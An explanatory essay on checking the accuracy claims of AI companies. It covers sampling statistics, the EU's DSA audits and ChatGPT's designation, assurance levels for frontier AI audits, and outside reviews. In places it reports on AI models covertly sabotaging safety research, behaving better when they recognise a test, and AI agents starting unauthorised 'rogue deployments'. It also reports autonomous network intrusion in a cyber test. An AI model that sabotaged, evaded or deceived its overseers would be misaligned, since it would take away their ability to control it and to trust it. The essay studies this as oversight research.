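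AI graders may also do worse on answers written by AI, which are the answers being checked here. *BenGER* (2026) tested AI grading of German law exercises and found that, overall, the grader's scores differed from human scores no more than human scores differed from each other. But on whether the final result was correct, its scores had a 0.76 correlation with human scores for solutions written by people and only 0.62 for solutions written by language models.

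Adding more AI graders helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI graders and calculated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent graders. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored the graders' shared mistakes.

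Human graders disagree too, especially when a question has no clear right answer. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated AI answers about business decisions, and the average correlation between two experts' ratings was just 0.16. Graders usually agree more on questions of fact, but they can still differ over whether an answer is wrong, outdated or merely incomplete.

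For such cases, Sekwenz and colleagues recommend a written codebook for each kind of risk, with at least two graders judging every item. The auditor should measure how often the graders agree and send their disagreements to a separate team of experts. The auditor should also report how many verdicts were disputed. Suppose that out of 3,000 answers, both graders mark 45 as wrong and only one grader marks another 30. The error rate is then between 1.5% and 2.5%, depending on how the experts decide, and that gap is as wide as the full margin for sampling error.

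### Testing a claim to catch errors

The same methods can test a company's claim that it detects inaccurate content, such as Amazon's. Suppose outsiders grade a random sample from the company's log and find 40 wrong answers, then check the company's own audit and find that it had already flagged 12 of them. The estimated catch rate is 12/40, or 30%. A Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works well for small samples, runs from about 18% to 45%. A claim that the audit catches most errors would therefore be very hard to defend.

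If 2% of answers are wrong, the outsiders would have to grade about 2,000 answers to find 40 wrong ones. To estimate the company's catch rate (the share of wrong answers it flags) to within five percentage points either way, they would need about 320 wrong answers, which means grading about 16,000. Exposing a very poor audit takes far fewer. If the company had flagged none of the 40 wrong answers, the outsiders could already be 95% confident that its catch rate was below about 7%.

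The estimate is valid only if the company flagged answers before it knew which ones were in the sample. If its staff found out and flagged ten more of the 40, the catch rate would appear to be 55%. To prevent this, the company can hand over a dated copy of all its flags before the outsiders draw their sample. Graders shouldn't see the flags either, since they might be more likely to call a flagged answer wrong.

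A sample that isn't random can be just as misleading. If the outsiders and the company's audit both start from user complaints, the answers they check will overlap heavily and the catch rate will look too high.

The sample can also understate how many errors the company catches. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish content sampled before a platform's moderation from content sampled after it, and the same distinction applies to an assistant that blocks some answers before users see them. A log of delivered answers omits the blocked ones. Suppose the system blocked 60 wrong answers for every 40 that users received, and the company later caught 12 of those 40. It would have caught 72 of 100 wrong answers, but the log would show only 12 of 40. The log therefore has to include blocked drafts, and the result should give separate counts of the errors the company stopped and those it found only after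 users had read them.

Outsiders should also count the correct answers that the company flagged, because a system that flags every answer has a catch rate of 100% but is unusable.

### Rare and severe errors

Some errors, such as a wrong dose of a medicine, are so harmful that even a tiny rate matters. One company that sells AI software to hospitals has advertised a rate of severe errors below 1 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, an assistant that gives 100 million answers a month will make about 1,000 severe errors in that time. A random sample of 3,000 answers will almost certainly contain none of them.

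An AI grader alone can't check the 300,000 answers needed to support such a claim. With a specificity of 0.97, it would wrongly flag about 9,000 correct answers while looking for perhaps three real errors. People would have to recheck every flagged answer, and they still wouldn't know which errors the grader had missed. Medical testing has the same problem with false alarms. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. Even if the test wrongly flags only 1 healthy person in 13,000, fewer than 5% of the people who test positive have the condition.

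Stratified sampling can greatly reduce the number of answers to check if severe errors are concentrated in a known part of the log. If they occur only in answers about medicines, and those make up 1% of all answers, an overall rate of 1 in 100,000 is a rate of 1 in 1,000 among answers about medicines. About 3,000 answers on that topic with no severe errors would then be enough. This assumes that severe errors don't happen elsewhere, which the checker has to test separately.

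Researchers with access to the model itself can check far fewer answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collect answers to a question from an altered, unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers far more often. They weight each answer by how likely the real model is to produce it compared with the unsafe version, so an answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts for a thousandth. With 500 answers, they can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, while ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers.

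This gives the risk for one question at a time, so a company would still need to know which questions people ask. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly addresses this by using a limited set of questions to forecast the risk across many more. It warns that small risks on each question can add up to a large total. The estimates can also be badly wrong, and some methods may return exactly zero for an event that is rare but possible. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes a way to score these methods that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

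## What the EU's mandatory platform audits found

Outsiders need a company's logs to sample its assistant's real answers, and few laws make companies open their records to a checker. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does this for the largest online services, which must hire an independent auditor every year. Companies have completed two rounds of audits and are now publishing the third. ChatGPT will soon have to be audited too.

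### The rules for companies and auditors

Article 37 of the law, reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires each very large service to undergo an audit at least once a year at its own expense. The auditor assesses whether the service met its duties under Chapter III, which cover areas such as transparency reports, complaints, advertising and risk assessment, and whether it kept any promises it made under the EU's codes of conduct. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that smaller services have fewer duties, which national authorities enforce, while the European Commission supervises the largest services itself.

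*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the details of the audits. The company chooses the auditor, and the two sign a contract that must appear in the audit report. According to Zornetta, the auditor can't have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, and it can't accept a fee that depends on the result or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. It needs expertise in risk management and in the technology, though several firms can pool theirs. It gets access to the company's data, documents, computer systems, staff and premises.

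For each duty, the auditor must aim for reasonable assurance and reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor without enough evidence to reach a conclusion issues a disclaimer of opinion and must explain why. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. It can reject them if it gives reasons and proposes another remedy. The company must publish the audit report three months after the audit ends, according to EUR-Lex.

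Auditors have to judge whether a transparency report is free of material errors and omissions. The regulation doesn't say how large an error has to be to count as material, so each audit firm decides for itself.

### The first round

Nineteen services published their first audit reports in late 2024.

| Auditor | Services | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| EY | Apple's App Store, Facebook, Instagram, Google Maps, Google Play, Google Search, Google Shopping, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat | 10 |
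| Deloitte | Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn, Zalando | 4 |
| KPMG | AliExpress, Amazon's store, TikTok | 3 |
| FTI Consulting | X | 1 |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia | 1 |

Zornetta's article attributes nine audits to EY, but the companies it lists as EY's clients had ten audited services between them, and the total reaches 19 only if EY did ten. Ten also fits the count in Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, which attributes 17 of the 19 audits to EY, Deloitte and KPMG.

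The results varied widely. Wikipedia passed its audit on all 77 duties that applied to it. Booking.com passed on 33 of 80 and failed on 17, and Deloitte couldn't reach a conclusion on the other 30.

Sources disagree on how many services had at least one failure. Zornetta's table of conclusions shows failures at eight of the 19, but KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that Wikipedia was the only service without one. Zornetta's own tables also conflict, since one lists no failures for Zalando and another marks it as failing on its transparency report. Much of this disagreement probably comes from different ways of labelling partial compliance. These discrepancies make a company's number of failures a poor guide to how it compares with another.

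### What auditors found in the companies' own figures

The audits of transparency reports are the closest thing so far to an audit of an AI company's published error rate. Twelve of the 19 services fully passed the audit of their basic duty to report on their content moderation. The other seven had problems ranging from missing categories to wrong numbers.

Deloitte applied Zalando's counting methods to the company's internal data, got different numbers from those Zalando had published, and concluded that the published report was incorrect. Unlike outsiders who compare a report with the EU's public database, Deloitte could tell which figure was wrong, because it had the data behind the report.

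Booking.com's report gave the wrong total and the wrong country breakdown for government orders about unsafe or illegal products. The company had also kept too few records for Deloitte to rely on its internal checks.

Deloitte could not tell whether LinkedIn's figures were right. LinkedIn had no list of the steps and computer systems that produced them, and the process was too complicated for Deloitte to design another test. An auditor would have the same problem if an AI company calculated its error rate with a series of undocumented scripts.

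X had left out the error rates of its automated moderation, the safeguards around it, and the grounds for users' complaints. FTI also reported that X "declined to engage in a live discussion" about its moderators' qualifications and language skills.

Some companies reported their own mistakes. Meta told EY that it had miscalculated figures about its moderators in two successive reports. Auditors found other failings because they had a definite standard to apply. YouTube's own benchmark was to send each moderation decision to the public database within four days, but it missed that deadline for 14% of decisions.

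These findings are good evidence that auditors with inside access can find errors in published numbers, but auditors also missed contradictions that anyone could see. FTI passed X on its duty to submit decisions to the database, even though X's records there and its transparency report contradicted each other on automated moderation. FTI seems to have checked that X was sending records without comparing them with the report. According to Zornetta, few auditors made that comparison systematically.

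### The second round and the start of the third

By the end of 2025, 23 services had published second-round reports. The fullest count of the results comes from KPMG, which audits Amazon and TikTok and has a commercial interest in showing that audits work. KPMG found that the share of negative conclusions had fallen from 11% to 6%, while the share of fully positive ones had risen from 72% to 79%. Results for the reporting duties also improved.

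| Duty | Negative, first round | Negative, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Report on content moderation | 31% | 22% |
| Report on disputes and suspended users | 36% | 24% |
| Send decisions to the public database | 26% | 14% |
| Report on moderators and on accuracy in each language | 31% | 14% |

Some of this improvement is probably real, because companies had a year to fix problems their auditors had pointed out. But KPMG's overall percentages seem to leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, since they add up to 100 without them. If an auditor withholds judgment instead of failing a company again, the negative share falls even if nothing at the company has changed. This happened at X, but X's nine failures in the first round were less than 1% of all conclusions and can't explain much of the drop. The mix of services also changed, with four new ones including the porn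 site Stripchat, which got the only fully positive report.

The overall opinions hardly improved. They were negative for 19 of the 23 services, since one failure is enough for a negative opinion. The share of services that failed to notify people properly of decisions about content they had reported rose from 15% to 43%.

Wikipedia went from no failures to the highest share of failures of any service, under the same auditor. The change looks larger than it was, because the auditor gave one verdict for each article of the law and KPMG counted that verdict once for every duty in the article. Even so, Wikipedia's conduct seems unlikely to have changed so much in a year, and its auditor may have become stricter.

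Standards also varied between auditors. In the second round, auditors gave some transparency reports a "positive with comments" conclusion even though the figures didn't match the company's internal data. A year earlier, Zalando had received a negative conclusion for a similar mismatch.

In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the 2026 round on 1 December, before companies had published all the documents. Child safety was the main theme, and most companies now compared their safeguards with the Commission's 2025 guidelines. They also treated generative AI as part of many risks, whereas a year earlier most had called it an emerging threat. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors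 for the second year running, so at least one auditor is willing to judge a company's reasoning as well as its paperwork. There does not yet appear to be a count of the 2026 conclusions to compare with KPMG's.

### Four criticisms, and the auditors' reasons

The lawyer Daniel Holznagel makes the most detailed criticism of the first round of audits in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. He objects that auditors took their criteria from the law's wording or from the client, tested too little, gave no opinion on algorithms, and reached no conclusion where the Commission was investigating.

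As criteria for its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of each duty and added "management's definition" of vague terms where Meta had one. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Meta defines this as seven or more violations in a year, and the penalty is a 24-hour regional block. Holznagel thinks this is surprisingly lenient, and he found no case where EY questioned one of Meta's definitions.

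EY's contract with Meta said that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. The big audit firms have a reasonable defense, because the Commission gave them no benchmarks and told them to draw on those of the company being audited. The firms had warned during the public consultation that letting auditors define the criteria would make audits harder to compare and could weaken auditors' independence.

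But to decide whether a company obeyed a law, an auditor has to decide what the law requires. The DSA requires very large services to offer recommendations that aren't based on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that this option didn't stay switched on in Facebook and Instagram. EY did not mention the problem, perhaps because it had never asked what would count as a genuine option. The audits did at least make Meta's definitions public, so other people can now challenge them.

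EY tested whether Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content. It described inspecting "a submission" and seeing that a receipt had gone out promptly. That shows the system can work, but not how often it fails. Holznagel wanted auditors to submit large numbers of reports, as was done in Germany under an earlier law.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok covered recommendations, advertising to minors, and advertising based on sensitive data, and found that auditors tested the same duties in different ways and with little technical depth. The auditors mostly used techniques from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure to see whether it works. These techniques suit accounting systems that behave the same way from day to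 day, but they are less suited to software that responds differently to each user.

Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study of how TikTok explains its recommendations. TikTok told test accounts that they had "commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed them, although the accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor reading TikTok's documentation would probably have missed this. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users and record what the service shows them. Outsiders test chatbots in much the same way, but an auditor could also compare the results with the company's logs.

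In its report on YouTube, EY gave no opinion or assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the service's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did review some of YouTube's code and confirmed that the main factors in its recommendations matched the public description. But it said that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may carry the biases of the people who programmed them.

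All of that is true, but it is a reason to test algorithms more. Auditors can use sampling to estimate how often algorithms go wrong. In an audit of an AI assistant, a disclaimer like EY's would exclude almost everything users care about, because such a system produces the answers.

In the first round, auditors withheld 53 conclusions because the Commission was investigating the company: 19 for AliExpress, 14 each for Facebook and Instagram, and six for TikTok. EY explained that the Commission might have significant evidence that contradicted EY's. Albert traces this practice to a position paper by the European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. He suspects that the firms also worry about their liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

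The official reason is weak because auditors never see all the evidence, and reasonable assurance doesn't require certainty. EY said Meta had cooperated fully, so EY could have reported its findings and added that the Commission might know more. Holznagel also points out that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip auditing a duty because that duty is under investigation.

Auditors have more reason to withhold conclusions on points of law. If the Commission is about to decide what a vague duty requires, an auditor's interpretation could soon be out of date. But the auditor could still report facts, such as how long a company took to answer complaints. Readers can lose useful information when auditors withhold conclusions. For example, AliExpress had the most withheld conclusions, and the Commission later fined it €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

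### How X replaced a critical auditor

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over how X assesses and reduces the risks its service creates for society. FTI still gave conclusions on those duties. In its August 2024 report, FTI passed X on 72 duties, failed it on nine, and reached no conclusion on two.

X was the only service in the first round to fail on risk management. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data separately, but it never produced the document. FTI also criticized X for counting its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" only as a safeguard. Under that policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and FTI expected X to consider the harm those posts could still do.

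X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, saying in its formal response that the Commission was still investigating, the law was unclear, and FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. X hired BDO for the second round. Following the industry group's guidance, BDO gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was investigating.

According to KPMG, X received no negative conclusions on any individual duty. Its auditor, BDO, still gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

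It is reasonable to suspect that X changed auditors to get a milder verdict, because it had just rejected FTI's findings and it chose a firm whose industry group advises against giving such conclusions. The change doesn't prove this, since companies are free to change auditors and some other EU rules require them to do so periodically. Either way, readers of the second audit can't tell whether X fixed the problems that FTI had found.

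On 5 December 2025, shortly after the second-round reports came out, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark misled users, that its public archive of advertisements lacked essential information, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to public data. The case about risk management stayed open.

FTI had been too generous on one of these points. After reviewing X's internal processes, it had concluded that X gave researchers the access to public data that the law requires, although the Commission had already accused X of withholding it. FTI's audit was more critical than most, but it too could go wrong by relying on X's account of its own procedures. Researchers who had asked X for data could have told FTI how those procedures worked in practice.

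### ChatGPT joins the list

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox very large online platforms. This brought the total to 28 services, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The three services have until January 2027 to comply with the stricter duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

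OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 159.1 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the legal threshold.

It wasn't obvious that ChatGPT was a search engine under the DSA, which defines one as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT writes an answer instead of just listing links. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, February 2026) argued that the law should classify a service by what it does for its users. The Commission took a similar view, calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to users' questions, including by searching the web, as Search Engine Journal reported.

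This leaves some doubt about conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search. Someone who asks for a pharmacy's opening hours today will probably get an answer based on a web search, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may get one from the model alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. But the designation of ChatGPT doesn't appear to separate its functions, and OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems" as well as the service itself. They think ordinary chat could count as a related system. This seems sensible, since the same models can write both kinds of answer, but the Commission hasn't yet decided.

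Once the stricter duties apply, vetted researchers can also request internal data to study the risks ChatGPT creates for society, or how well OpenAI reduces them. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can ask for the service's publicly accessible data. This second right may be less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private.

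ChatGPT's first audit report is due by about January 2028, and the public should see it by that spring. Under the Delegated Regulation, the audit period begins four months after notification, and the auditor must finish its report within a year of the period's start. By the time the report is public, OpenAI will almost certainly have replaced the models that ChatGPT used when the audit period began.

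### An audit of duties, not of answers

ChatGPT could pass this audit and still give many wrong answers, because Chapter III contains no general duty to be accurate. The auditor will check things like whether OpenAI deals with reports of illegal content, keeps a public archive of its advertisements and assesses the risks that the law lists.

The audit will also be narrower than a social network's. In the first round, 34 duties applied to Google Search and 32 to Bing, compared with 66 for Facebook. Neither search engine had to send its moderation decisions to the public database or report the accuracy of its automated moderation in each EU language. The same exemptions should apply to ChatGPT unless the Commission also designates it as a platform.

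The duties on risk come closest to covering accuracy. OpenAI must assess and reduce the harm that ChatGPT could do to elections, public health and minors, among other things, and false answers can contribute to all three kinds of harm. The Delegated Regulation requires auditors to examine whether a company's safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective".

Suppose OpenAI lists false voting information as a risk and directs users to official websites as a safeguard. If the auditor works as most have so far, it will confirm that OpenAI scored the risk, wrote a policy and put the safeguard in place. To find out whether the safeguard works, the auditor would have to draw a random sample of real voting questions from ChatGPT's log, grade the answers, and compare the error rates with and without the safeguard. The rules allow this and give the auditor the access it would need.

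However, the rules don't set an acceptable error rate. The auditor would have to set a limit itself or accept the company's, as EY accepted Meta's definitions. If the Commission opened an investigation into ChatGPT's effect on elections, an auditor that followed the industry group's guidance would probably give no conclusion on that subject.

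## Reviews of AI companies by outsiders with inside access

The auditor who examines ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act will have a legal right to see OpenAI's records. Other outsiders usually get inside access to an AI company only when the company invites them. Several leading companies have invited outsiders in the past few years, usually to check how dangerous their newest models are.

### What a reviewer can learn inside

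A reviewer with inside access can sample the answers in a company's logs and also learn how the company works. Internal test results show whether the company ran ten tests and published only the best three. Records of decisions show whether managers released a model after it had failed a test, and interviews can show whether staff follow the written policy.

A reviewer may also get access to models that customers can't use, including unreleased ones and versions with the safeguards switched off. If the public version of a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, someone who can test only that version can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or was blocked by its safeguards. The difference matters because people regularly find ways around safeguards.

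Inside access has already led to some fixes. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that government institutes in the UK and the US found safety problems in unreleased models, and that the developers dealt with these problems before release. But reviewers with access may still not get a complete picture, because the company usually decides which documents, staff and models they see.

### Four levels of assurance

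*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that also proposed legal protection for testers, contains the most detailed plan for such reviews. It covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. In an audit, as the paper defines it, an independent third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information" verifies a company's claims about safety and security and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards.

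The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor still has to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through the API, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
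| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Also samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and incidents, and staff from several departments | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, and broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including the models' inner workings and training data | Most concealment, and large training runs that the company did not disclose | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
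| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, the computing hardware, and sites inspected at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Suppose a company claims that its assistant gets fewer than 1% of questions about medicines wrong. At AAL-1, an auditor could put its own questions to the model but would have to trust the company's account of its test. At AAL-2, the auditor could rerun part of the test, look for worse results that the company had not published, and check that the tested model is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor would still be involved when the company updated the model, and could withdraw its conclusion if the error rate rose. An auditor would need AAL-4 to be confident that the company had not forged the logs.

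The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its very rough price estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and possibly several million dollars a year for the higher levels. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was feasible. The paper predicted that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

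Although AAL-1 is also called "limited assurance", these levels don't correspond neatly to the ones accountants use. Accountants can give reasonable assurance on a narrow question, as EY did on Meta's calculations. An AAL-1 audit addresses a much harder question, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and its conclusions are less certain. The paper acknowledges that some other industries would not call AAL-1 work an audit.

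### How far practice falls short

By this definition, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Most evaluators had only the access any customer has. The few with more access worked under confidential contracts, and companies could influence what these evaluators examined, when they examined it and what they published. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Reviews were voluntary, concentrated at a few companies, and rarely repeated when a company changed its product.

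Evaluators also concentrated on single models and paid little attention to how the company was run. The paper calls the resulting mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the whole. An auditor might find that a company's main chatbot is well protected while staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. The company might also connect the chatbot to a new tool or loosen a filter soon after it passes the audit. Or a company with a well-protected public product might secure its own computers so poorly that a thief could copy the model and run it without any safeguards.

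The paper's diagnosis is persuasive, but many of its authors would benefit if companies followed its advice. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that evaluate AI models and would get more work as a result.

### The industry's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, describes three uses for outsiders in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Outsiders can confirm a company's own work by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, and supply expertise the company lacks, for example in biology.

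Rerunning a company's test is worth the trouble because, according to the report, outsiders who do so often find subtle problems, such as programming errors in the original or results that change with small differences in wording. An outsider repeating OpenAI's HealthBench test might have found the wrong setting that OpenAI corrected in September 2026. People who only review documents, according to the same report, see how a safeguard is supposed to work but not how it performs under stress.

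On several other points, the two documents disagree.

| Question | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do the review? | Independent third parties only | Mainly outsiders, but sufficiently independent staff can do some of the testing |
| What does it cover? | The whole company, including internal models, security and management | Severe risks from particular models, and the safeguards against them |
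| How much does the reviewer see? | Whatever the assurance level requires, up to everything | The "minimum information necessary" |
| Who decides when and how deeply to look? | The auditor can set its methods and widen its inquiry | The developer decides when to involve outsiders and how deeply |
| What does the public learn? | The scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, in a standard summary | Rules for sharing findings are left for later work |

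The disagreement about staff reviewers matters most for assurance claims. Companies can have internal auditors, who check other teams' work and don't report to those teams. They know the systems better than any outsider and can find real faults. But their pay, promotion and shares come from the company they are checking, and an outsider can't tell whether a manager told them to drop a finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore treats internal audit as useful but too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance.

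The Forum has good reason to want limits on access. A leaked model or a description of how to defeat its safeguards could do great harm, and few outside organizations are secure enough to hold either. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors work on company premises or on monitored computers, much as a prospective buyer's lawyers examine confidential files before a merger. This would solve much of the security problem without letting the company decide what the auditor needs to know.

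### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR is a US nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, for instance by secretly undermining research meant to keep later models safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is an outside assessment of that argument.

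Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages that it had removed from the public version. METR also received a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and written or spoken answers to more than two dozen questions. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have hurt Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though part of one could have been published with little harm. Readers can't check removed passages themselves, so it helps to have someone outside the company say whether the company hid anything important.

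METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major objections to the reasoning. First, the model might have behaved better in some tests because it recognized them as tests. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do on its own. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR didn't expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. No reviewer would have had that evidence before the release.

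In private exchanges, METR learned things that readers of Anthropic's report could not have known. Anthropic told METR that its automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had then done a basic manual check of those tasks, and METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments.

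This seems to me the best argument for inside access, because even careful reading would not have exposed the faulty experiment. But METR learned of it from Anthropic. METR mostly examined documents and answers that Anthropic supplied, so it could find weak reasoning much more easily than concealment. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a similar METR review from 2025 among the first AAL-1 audits.

### Whether the company can change the review

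A company needs to be able to correct a reviewer's factual mistakes, but the same conversation gives it a chance to talk the reviewer out of a fair criticism. During the 2025 review, METR (2025) and Anthropic each revised their documents several times. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk by automating research. It published both its original assessment and an updated one, and told readers to refer to the original. Publishing both versions is a simple safeguard because anyone can see what changed.

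METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small deployments of this kind, but couldn't make them hard to shut down.

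The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But they decided which of their non-public information METR could publish. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

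Before approving the use of its information, any company could also withdraw without METR disclosing it. Readers can't know whether a fifth company took part, disliked what METR found and withdrew. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, partly because its work depends on good relations with them. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but readers should treat the absence of criticism of a particular company as very weak evidence in that company's favor.

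The exercise went further than AAL-1 in some respects, since METR looked at four whole companies and models the public had never used, but it fell short of AAL-2 in others because METR relied heavily on what the companies told it. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### A government test that supported OpenAI's own rating

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so it can publish technical findings without depending on fees from AI companies. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems since its founding in 2023. One of its latest tests concerned a company's claim that its own model might be extremely dangerous.

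OpenAI rates its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and its highest rating is "Critical". OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. It later rated the model Critical, which SecurityWeek reported would require extra safeguards before release.

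The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

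Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs. If its true success rate under these conditions were below about 78%, the chance of 12 straight successes would be less than 5%. So the small number of runs isn't a serious weakness.

The test conditions matter more. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A test on one simulated network also can't show that a model would succeed against "many" real systems, as the first part of OpenAI's definition requires. The test is more relevant to the second part. It is strong evidence that OpenAI was right not to choose a lower rating, but it doesn't quite prove that the models meet the definition.

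The institute needed inside access because it tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The result therefore can't show whether the safeguards work. Checking a claim that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra is safe to use would require a different test, in which skilled people tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

In financial auditing, the company usually pays the auditor. Accounting firms that earned a large share of their income from a few clients failed to stop frauds such as Enron's, and *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts the same conflict of interest in AI auditing. It recommends that fees never depend on the result, that no single client provide too much of an auditor's income, and that lead auditors own no direct stake in the company. Many of the people best qualified to audit an AI company used to work at one and still own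 shares in it. The paper also recommends that auditors find ways to be paid by someone other than the company under review, and it called for progress on this by the end of 2026. The Frontier Model Forum also left funding as a problem for the future.

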